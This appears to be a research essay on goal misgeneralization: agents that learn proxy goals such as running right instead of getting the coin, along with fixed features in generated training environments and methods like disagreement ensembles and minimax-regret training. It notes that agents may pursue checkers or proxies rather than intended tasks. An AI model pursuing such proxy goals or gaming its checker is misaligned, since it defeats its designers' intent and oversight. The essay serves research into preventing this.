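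Theorem 1 of the paper gives the general condition. Suppose deployment will fix some variables at the value z, and the agent also observes a context c. Let Y be the outcome it cares about, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the training data for a decision d, write q for the probability that c and z occur together, m for the average of Y when they do, and r for the probability that z doesn't occur. Let q′, m′ and r′ be the same quantities for a decision d*. The observer can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

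mq / (q + r) − (m′q′ + r′) / (q′ + r′) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest value of d that is compatible with the training data, and the second is the highest value of d*. As z becomes rarer in training, q and q′ go to 0 while r and r′ go to 1, so the first fraction tends to 0/1 and the second to 1/1. The left side therefore tends to −1, its lowest possible value, and the observer can rule out nothing. The theorem assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability in training, so it does not cover a feature that is exactly constant in training, which is the limiting case.

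The condition is hard to meet well before that limit. Suppose there is no context and z is equally common under both decisions, with probability p, and let g be the difference between their average outcomes when z occurs. Then the inequality becomes p(1 + g) > 1. Since g is at most 1, p must be more than one half. So if z occurs in only 40% of training, the observer can't rule out d*, even if d always succeeds and d* always fails when z occurs. This is because the patients whose blood pressure happened to be 1 may differ in hidden ways from the patients whose blood pressure the drug will change.

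Designers can avoid this problem by setting z themselves. Bellot and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that have learned how their decisions work in several environments. If one of those environments fixes z at its deployment value, the formula for that environment reduces to an ordinary comparison of average outcomes in the given context. This is a strong argument for randomizing every feature designers can set, but it doesn't help with features they can't set.

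The ambiguity here concerns the agent's beliefs, while the argument about R and G concerns its goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two are related. A goal and a model of the world together determine a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal from the policy and the model, and the paper's own method recovers the model from the policy and the goal. Someone who has only the policy may be unable to recover either. If the mouse walks to the corner in 2027, it may want to reach the corner, or it may want cheese and expect to find it there.

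Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which an observer can extract from the agent's choices. An observer could use this result to learn what the mouse believes about mazes. But the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the effects of actions don't change over time. The first assumption fails if the state includes the year, because the mouse can't return from 2027 to 2026.

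If the observer is also unsure about the goal, she can predict even less. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good. By the system's own standard, B could then do up to 0.64 worse than A, rather than 0.4, and A could do up to 0.82 worse than B, rather than 0.8. With no assumption about how the system's notion of health relates to the measured outcome, both figures rise to 1, and the observer can't use the training data to predict which the system will choose.

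### Does the argument forbid all learning?

A critic could object that the construction proves too much, because it works for any feature and any behaviour. "Walk around walls until the end of 2026 and into them from then on" fits the mouse's training as well as "walk around walls" does. Similarly, a program that recognizes cats has never trained on photographs from next year. If the construction were a reason to expect the mouse's goal to change on 1 January, it would also be a reason to expect its abilities to change, but machine learning systems don't break down every New Year.

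The objection succeeds against anyone who infers from the construction alone that failure is likely, because the construction shows only that the training data leave the goal open. The data leave everything else about new situations open too, and learning still works because inductive bias determines how the network generalizes. The mouse will presumably keep walking around walls in January because nothing in the way networks learn makes them treat that date as special. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that if the states an agent can reach in deployment are very different from those in training, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem characterizes the possibility of goal misgeneralization and does not model this bias. The likelihood of failure therefore depends on whether the bias favours the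 intended goal.

The general success of machine learning is only weak evidence that a system will keep pursuing the intended goal when a feature that was constant in training changes. Walking around walls is useful to a mouse whether it wants cheese or wants to reach the corner, so even if the mouse can still do this after the New Year, we don't know which goal it will pursue.

Not all the goals that fit the construction look contrived. Let z be the location of the cheese, z₀ the top right corner, and R2 the reward for reaching that corner. When the cheese is in the corner, R and R2 are the same, so "R when z = z₀, otherwise R2" simplifies to "reach the corner". This goal is about as simple as the intended one, so a bias toward simple goals would not obviously rule it out. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained usually went to the corner.

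The goal "cheese until the end of 2026, corner from then on" has no such short form. A network with this goal would have to represent the cheese, the corner and the date, and representing the last two would never increase its reward during training. A preference for simple solutions should therefore make such a goal less likely to be learned, but the size of this effect in real networks has to be measured by experiment.

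## Procedurally generated environments and the features they leave fixed

The mouse and its mazes come from a family of simple video games in which a program builds every level. Such a program can produce billions of levels, but they differ only in the features its programmers chose to randomize. Langosco and colleagues used these games to study which goal an agent learns when one important feature never varies, and what changes when that feature does vary. Developers now generate training environments for language models in much the same way.

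### How a level generator works

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. A number called a seed determines all of the level generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear.

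We can write a level as

g(x₁, …, xₙ; c₁, …, cₘ).

In a procedurally generated environment, some features depend on the seed, and the rest stay fixed because the code does not randomize them. In CoinRun, the fixed features include the starting point at the far left, the single coin at the far right, the rule that touching an obstacle is fatal, and the limit of 1,000 steps. Each new seed changes only the combination of seed-dependent features, so designers can generate an enormous number of levels without increasing the number of features that vary.

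A fixed feature may also be a relation between things that vary. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, but levels differ in length, so the coin's distance from the start varies. Someone who looked only at the coin's coordinates might conclude that the generator randomizes them.

Randomizing the coin's position would not have been hard. In a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins at random over the platforms of each level. But they designed CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, which did not require varying the coin's position.

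### What more levels taught the agents

To measure this, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply of levels. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, then tested it on new levels. The table gives average success rates over five runs for the better of two network designs.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
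|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents trained on 100 levels largely memorized them. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about 2 million different ones and did as well on new levels as on those it had trained on.

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Across the suite, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

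These results are strong evidence that varied levels produce robust abilities, but they don't show what the agents were trying to reach. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so the coin was at the right end of every level. An agent that ran to the right and ignored coins could have scored just as well.

Cobbe and colleagues write that an agent must learn a policy that is "robust across all axes of variation". Their appendix lists those axes for each game, and for CoinRun they are the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles, along with the artwork and backgrounds that vary in every game. The position of the coin is not on the list. Other games in the suite also keep a reward in the same part of the level. In Ninja, the character collects a mushroom at the end of the level, and in Climber, the final platform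 always has a star on it.

### Moving the coin in one level out of fifty

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was at the right end of each level, next to a wall, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

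The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the percentage of levels in which the coin appeared at a random place. With random placement in just 2% of levels, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and higher percentages reduced this further.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often it would miss an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed the visible coin less often than this. The coin therefore had some influence on their behavior, and "run to the right" only approximately describes their goal.

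As with the mouse, adding more levels of the original kind would not have helped. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the levels created about 2,000 levels in which the two goals could require different routes.

It is still surprising that so few levels with a randomly placed coin were enough. An agent that always runs right loses at most 2% of the available reward in this mixture. In the earlier CoinRun experiments, agents trained on unlimited levels still failed about 2% of the time, so an agent that ignored the coin would have lost no more reward than those agents lost through ordinary failures. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument, training that stops within 2% of the best average reward could have produced an agent that always runs right. The result was better than this argument guarantees, probably because the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy even when it is close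 to the best average. If episodes last at most 1,000 steps, as in the original CoinRun, 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes. Roughly 4,000 or more of these would have had a randomly placed coin, and each time the agent missed it, it earned 0 instead of 10. But the 2% figure comes from one game and one learning algorithm, and other environments may need a larger share.

Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end of the level, but the wall is still always at that end. To find out which of the three mattered, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their agent. The actor chooses what to do, while the critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the actor learns from these estimates. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers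 then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 cases and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimates were highest just in front of it. The training levels were compatible with both goals, and the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

### Cheese near the corner

In Procgen's original maze game, the cheese is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues removed this variation to produce the mouse that heads for the corner. They then restored it gradually by placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

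The coin experiment placed the reward anywhere in a few levels, whereas the maze experiment moved it a short distance in most levels. With a larger region for the cheese, it is no longer in the corner in every training level, but it is still always in the upper right. A mouse that goes to the upper right and then looks for the cheese does well in all of these mazes, and no training level has the cheese at the bottom left.

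Detours also reduced this mouse's reward very little. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.999 per step, so reaching the cheese 20 steps late reduced the reward by only about 2%, and training put little pressure on the mouse to head straight for the cheese. The two games differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives designers a reason to check how widely a feature varies as well as whether it varies.

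### Keys and chests

The third experiment took place in a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it came across. When it reached a chest while holding a key, the chest opened, the key disappeared and the agent got a reward. Keys earned no reward by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. The agent can open at most 5 chests, and every key is worth collecting. An agent that mainly looks for keys will open many chests on its way, since they are plentiful and open on contact. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, only 5 of the keys are useful.

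Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

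The fixed feature here was the ratio of keys to chests, whereas the coin and the cheese each stayed in one place. A generator could randomize the number of keys, the number of chests and the position of every object, and still keep this ratio the same in every level. In another maze from the same paper, the fixed feature was the pairing of a colour with a shape. To notice such features, designers have to check combinations of parameters as well as each parameter separately, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters.

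### Generated tasks for language models

Many developers now train language models as agents that use tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to search a shop's products or place an order. Generators of training environments often use language models too, to write the code for each environment.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such systems. Scale-SWE uses three language-model agents to create programming tasks by building the environment and writing the tests and problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break command-line environments to collect data about errors. AutoEnv has produced 36 game-like environments, including mazes.

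*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of tasks from the variety of the environments. In its generator, SynthAPI, a language model writes apps, such as a shop or a music player, with a median of 144 functions each. The model then writes tasks for each app. A task consists of an instruction, a starting database, a program that checks whether the task is complete, and a program that solves it. SynthAPI keeps a task only if the checker rejects the starting state and accepts the state after the solver has run.

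The designers choose the number of apps A, the number of instructions per app T, the number of starting databases per instruction S, and the number of batches of data in each database D. All batches but the first contain irrelevant data. The total number of tasks is A × T × S. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different combinations and found that this formula fits their scores:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν.

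Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from the data. A score of 0 means no improvement over the original model, and 1 is the best result that any trained model achieved. Since the second factor can't exceed 1, adding instructions for the same apps can only bring the score closer to a ceiling set by the first factor. Adding apps, databases or irrelevant data raises that ceiling. The ceiling is built into the formula, but the formula predicted the results of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

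The benefit of variety depended on the number of training tasks and the size of the model. With between 64 and 512 tasks, models trained on 8 apps did best, and 64 apps were clearly better only from about 4,000 tasks. A direct comparison used two training sets of 32,768 tasks each. One had 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, and the other had 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and more irrelevant data. On the harder part of AppWorld, a test with unfamiliar apps, a model with 4 billion parameters had a success rate of 45.0% when trained on the more varied set, compared with 38.4% when trained on the other. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

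In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools, and trained models on 526 of them by reinforcement learning. For their smallest model, training on 10 environments severely damaged performance, training on 100 improved it greatly, and training on 526 improved it further. This result resembles the early Procgen findings. *SynthTools* (2025) describes an even larger collection, in which language models simulate the tools.

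The table lists some of what these generators vary and what they hold fixed.

| Suite | Size | Varies | Holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAPI | 64 apps, 458,752 tasks | Apps, instructions, starting databases, irrelevant data | One app per task, unambiguous instructions, no user to consult, actions written as Python code, a checker |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks | Scenarios, databases, tools, tasks | One protocol for calling tools, login already completed, at most 20 turns in training, a checker |
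| *SynthTools* | 6,800 environments, 79,925 tasks | Subject area, difficulty, length, the make-up of the solution | Every task solvable and checkable |

A feature that stays fixed during training doesn't necessarily cause trouble when it changes later. Each SynthAPI task uses only one app, while some AppWorld tasks combine information from several. Training on the full SynthAPI collection still raised the smaller model's success rate on the harder part of AppWorld from 14.7% to 66.4%.

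Wang and colleagues trained models in environments that contain no situations in which the agent should refuse to act. Their model with 8 billion parameters improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on a general test of tool use, but its score on the part that tests for hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The smaller and larger models hardly changed on that part. Wang and colleagues think the likely cause of the drop is a reward for correctly formatted tool calls, which always encouraged tool use and penalized refusals. If so, adding tasks that call for a refusal would not be enough unless the developers also changed the reward.

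### The program around the model

Developers often keep the harness fixed too. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the program that connects a language model to its environment. It supplies the standing instructions, defines the tools and controls when the model gets a turn. The same programming task can run in many harnesses, so researchers can vary the harness without changing the task.

*DCAS* (2026) reports such a test with four leading open models of about 30 billion parameters. Each did worse in at least one harness it had not trained in, and the largest drop was from 49.7% of tasks solved to 20.4%. Some of this is due to the harnesses themselves, because the original models, before they were trained for programming, also did worst in the harness where that drop occurred. But the original models' results varied less across harnesses than those of any model trained for programming.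 *Orchard* (2026) likewise calls dependence on the harness "severe" when training uses only one.

Other experiments found less dependence on the training harness. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in one harness improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two unfamiliar ones. Training in all three raised those gains to 9.5 and 20.3 points and also improved results in the first harness. The training method also seems to matter. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to imitate examples from one harness produced valid submissions only 17.7% of the time in another. A model trained by reinforcement learning, also in a single harness, did so 83.9% of the time.

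Training on several harnesses is the counterpart of moving the coin, but it has worked less reliably. *DCAS* describes a model that still depended on the conventions of its training harnesses after training on a mixture of formats. *Harness-S* (2026) presents a method that did better than a fixed mixture, though its model still scored lower in unfamiliar harnesses than in its own. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), however, reports that one model performed well in a range of harnesses, and describes this as consistent with the varied tools and formats in its training data. The results may be mixed because a harness combines many features at once, so three harnesses cover very few of the possible combinations, whereas a generator can place the coin anywhere along a level.

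Most of these are failures of ability. *Orchard*, for example, describes models that fail because they get the format wrong, which is more like a mouse bumping into walls than one walking to the wrong corner. The experiments show that trained models can come to depend on a feature that never changed, but they provide little evidence about which goals the models learned.

The checker is harder to vary than the harness. Developers can run the same task in another harness, but they can't simply leave out the checker, because it supplies the reward or, in Szot and colleagues' experiments, selects the examples that the model learns to imitate. *EnvFactory* (2026) identifies the shortage of environments with checkable results as one of two bottlenecks in training tool-using agents. Every training task in SynthAPI and Agent World Model has a checker. In SynthAPI it is a program that inspects the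 database, and in Agent World Model it is a language model that reads the agent's actions and a program's report on the database. Wherever the checker is right, an agent that aims to satisfy it behaves the same way as one that aims to complete the task.

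## Features no designer thought to vary

People had noticed every fixed feature described so far, from the coin's position to the checker. An unanticipated feature is one that could separate the intended goal from another goal, but nobody considered it when choosing the training levels. It may be very easy to vary. Randomizing an object's colour takes a line or two of code, but a designer will write it only if they suspect that colour matters.

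Designers can't take precautions against a feature they haven't thought of, but they can if they know about the feature and it is only impractical to vary. The mouse's designers know that no training maze is wider than 25 squares, so they can describe the levels missing from training and keep the mouse out of larger mazes until they have tested it there.

### A yellow line and a yellow gem

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze so that the agent couldn't use the line's position as a proxy. They then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where the red line lay on the only route to the gem).

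Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's behavior goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". In training, the rewarded object was always a yellow line. A designer who had never imagined a yellow gem would have had no opinion about one, so neither choice was wrong until she saw the gem and decided what she wanted. In the cheese experiment, by contrast, everyone agreed in advance that the mouse should go to the cheese.

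Langosco and colleagues had anticipated a conflict between colour and shape and set up this test on purpose. Later work found that the agents were probably using something more specific than colour as people see it.

### One training procedure, several goals

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They first found a weakness in the original test. The program shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so the agent often couldn't see the red line it seemed to be rejecting.

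They fixed this by using mazes of 5 by 5 squares and objects in pure colours. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

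Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how computers store pictures. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and the green channel. An agent can find it using either one, and the reward doesn't favour one over the other. Its choice of channel then determines what it can see in the tests:

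| Test on a black background | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

If this is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, with the rest unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape too. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one channel. These agents split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, although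 the researchers had expected no goal misgeneralization.

Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. Only one of them, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains 100 agents has only about an 18% chance of producing even one like it. (A rate based on a single case is very uncertain.)

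The agents in each group had the same reward and trained on levels from the same distribution, but they ended up with different goals. Because the seed changes both the starting weights and the levels drawn, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn, an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may no longer hold if its designers retrain it with another seed.

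*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that shape usually mattered more than colour in mazes too. The study recorded how 298 agents chose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores assigned to the objects from three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A model with 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history. But the researchers supplied the model with a list of colours and shapes, so it couldn't reveal that a goal depended on something else.

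### Training models to disagree

Designers could instead use a program to look for the features. One method trains several models that agree on the training data and disagree on new data, and then finds out which of them is right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a program that has to tell cows from camels. In training, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the program can succeed by recognizing either the animal or the background. The designers also have new photographs without labels, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. The method works as follows:

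1. Build one network with two outputs, called heads, and train both to label the training photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, penalize the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the new photographs. This quantity measures how much one prediction reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent.
3. Find the new photographs on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
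4. Keep the head that gets more of these right.

The penalty is on mutual information because a head that always contradicted the other would still be relying on the same feature. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new photographs. A head that recognizes animals and a head that recognizes backgrounds then agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. The penalty therefore favours heads that use different features, even though nobody has told the program that backgrounds matter. (An additional penalty discourages heads from giving nearly all the new photographs the same label.)

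Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird during training. The method classified 82.4% of photographs correctly on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models. With 4 labelled photographs from the new data, it outperformed two other methods that had 128.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent's goal in *CoinRun*, using an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained in levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward information, and stored images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting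 the coin.

A person could then choose between the two functions by looking at a typical image for each, which takes a single bit of feedback. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version used no human feedback and maximized the average of the two functions. The table gives results for levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
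|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The agent that used the person's choice also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, which suggests that its goal had changed. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, perhaps partly because it died or got stuck. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues don't explain how it generates its two functions, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

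The experiment also depended on the 50 levels in which the experimenters had moved the coin. ACE didn't need to be told that the coin's position mattered, but the experimenters already knew it did. Designers who had never thought of moving the coin would have had to get such levels from deployment, or from a generator that happened to vary the coin's position for some other reason.

### When the new data look like the old

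Suppose the new photographs again show only cows on grass and camels on sand, in equal numbers. The animal head and the background head always agree, so their mutual information is one bit, the maximum. The network can reduce it only by mislabelling photographs like those it trained on. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that two leading methods of this kind fall to chance accuracy as the correlation in the new data becomes complete.

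Adding more heads doesn't solve the problem. Suppose four new images must each be labeled 0 or 1, and the correct labels are 1111. Consider seven heads that output 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of them agree on at most two images, so they are as diverse as the method requires, but none labels more than two images correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that 2n − 1 diverse hypotheses about n images can all do no better than chance.

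In experiments, two hypotheses are often enough, and Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more. They attribute this to the network's own inductive bias. They tested this with two kinds of network and two sets of new data. On one set, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet, a common design for images, reached 56.7%. On the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

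Recent work improves parts of the method. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) trains classifiers on different random subsets of the data and penalizes similarity between the classifiers. This combination did best on all four datasets in one comparison. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that perfectly optimizing some common training objectives for making models disagree need not produce the greatest disagreement, and proposes a replacement. *REALITrees* (2026) enumerates every decision tree that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. This removes the risk of missing a hypothesis, but only among trees that use the features the designers supplied.

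Other methods look for suspicious features in the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) finds attributes of texts that are associated with a label and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. Its definition counts an attribute value a as associated with a label y if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

A phrase that appears mostly in texts with one label meets this definition. But if the attribute has the value a in every training text, conditioning on it changes nothing and the two sides are equal, so the definition excludes every training constant.

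*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing a language model's fine-tuning data with what the model learned earlier. If every fine-tuning example is in the voice of a certain persona, the method can detect the persona because the original model assigns the persona a lower probability than the task. This works only if the persona and the task were unrelated in the earlier data, so the method still depends on data in which the two vary separately.

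A model's uncertainty doesn't reliably reveal the missing feature either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that a model that has learned the wrong feature bases its confidence on that feature, so it can be very confident where it is wrong. An agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations would need some other way to recognize those situations.

The limit is the same as for training constants. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that a learner may be unable to identify the right features, even with unlimited data, if a misleading correlation doesn't vary between the training environments.

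### Can a list of features be complete?

Even if designers vary every feature they can think of, they can't use the training results to establish that no other feature matters. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses 24 objects, which come in four colours and six shapes. If an agent trains with only one of them, the reward gives no information about the other 23. Each of those could be part of the agent's goal or not, so 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different goals fit the training.

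The designers can eliminate all but one of these goals by including all 24 objects with the correct rewards. But suppose the objects can also be small, and every object in training was large. Then there are 24 small objects the agent has never seen, and 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, goals that fit the training rewards. That is more than there were at the start, because of one overlooked feature with two values. The designers could not detect this from a perfect training record. They can add size to the list of features they vary, but the same could happen with texture or orientation, and they can't confirm from the training results that the list is complete.

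A critic could reply that designers need to cover only the features that the network can represent and tends to use. The agents in the yellow-line experiments had no memory and saw only the current picture, so their behaviour couldn't depend on the date or the number of steps taken unless these affected the picture. Most of the 8.4 million goals are also arbitrary collections of objects that a network is unlikely to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* modelled each agent's preferences among all 24 objects with just ten numbers.

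Designers can vary a feature without identifying it exactly. If the lines in training had been red, green or blue at random, an agent that used only one colour channel would have missed two thirds of them against a black background. Randomizing colour would therefore have prevented reliance on a single channel, even if the designers didn't know about channels.

Research on which features networks rely on can help designers decide what to vary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that networks rely more on features that are more "available", meaning easier to extract from the input, sometimes even when other features predict the answer better. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), early in training networks rely on whatever varies most in the raw data, often colour or background.

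The reply makes the problem much smaller, but it assumes that designers know which features their network will prefer, and the evidence about those preferences is inconsistent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites a study in which image classifiers preferred colour, followed by scale, shape and orientation, whatever the network design. Yet among the 298 maze agents, shape usually mattered more than colour. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, shifted a network's reliance from one half of an image to the other. Agent-439 had the same design and training procedure as the 511 agents that did not share its strong preference for the white gem, so a list based on what such networks usually prefer could have missed the feature it used.

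## Searching for environments that separate two goals

Designers who can't list every feature that matters can have a program do part of the search. The program looks for levels in which the current policy gets much less reward than it could, and trains the policy on those instead of on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. A mouse that ignores cheese does badly in levels where the cheese has moved, so the program should keep choosing such levels until the mouse goes to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when this method is guaranteed to succeed and tried it in three grid worlds.

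### How rare levels let a proxy goal through

They describe the move from training to deployment with three numbers: the shortfall C that defines a distinguishing level, the share α of such levels in training, and the larger share β in deployment. Only distinguishing levels penalize pursuing the proxy goal. The dangerous case is α near 0 and β near 1.

For example, suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and somewhere a corner-seeking mouse never passes in the other 1%. This mouse averages 0.99 in training, while a cheese-seeking mouse averages 1. If training can stop at any policy within ε = 0.01 of the best average, it can produce either mouse. Now suppose the cheese is in the corner in only 10% of deployment levels and off the corner-seeking mouse's path in the rest. The corner-seeking mouse averages 0.1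 there, and the cheese-seeking mouse still averages 1.

Training can return a proxy-seeking policy whenever α ≤ ε. Theorem 1 shows that at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than βC of the intended reward there. With C = 0.9, βC is 0.81, and the mouse in the example loses 0.9.

Longer training can reduce ε. But the designers would have to get it below α, and they can't calculate α without knowing which proxy goal to worry about.

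### Training against the worst levels

The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst levels instead of its average. Write G(π, Λ) for the average regret of a policy π when levels come from a distribution Λ. Training for minimax expected regret looks for the policy that minimizes

max G(π, Λ),

where the maximum runs over every distribution on the level space, however unlike the training distribution. We can picture this as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and picks the levels where its regret is greatest. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01 in training, but its worst-case regret is 1, because the adversary can pick nothing but mazes in which the cheese has moved.

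By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best intended reward on any deployment distribution over the same levels. A policy that can observe which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. The proof doesn't use α or the proxy goal, so the designers don't need to know what the wrong goal might be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies with a worst-case regret of at most ε come within ε of the best reward on every distribution.

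Both theorems use the symbol ε, but a worst-case regret of ε is much harder to achieve than an average regret of ε, since the average can be tiny even when regret in a single maze is 1. The guarantee also weakens to ε + δ if the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the worst. An adversary that never encountered a maze with moved cheese would measure no regret for the corner-seeking mouse, so δ would be 1 and the guarantee would rule nothing out.

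A small regret can still be harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticizes results that compare performance only with the optimum, because that comparison doesn't distinguish a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. A regret of 0.01 could mean that the mouse always arrives slightly late or that it loses everything one time in a hundred.

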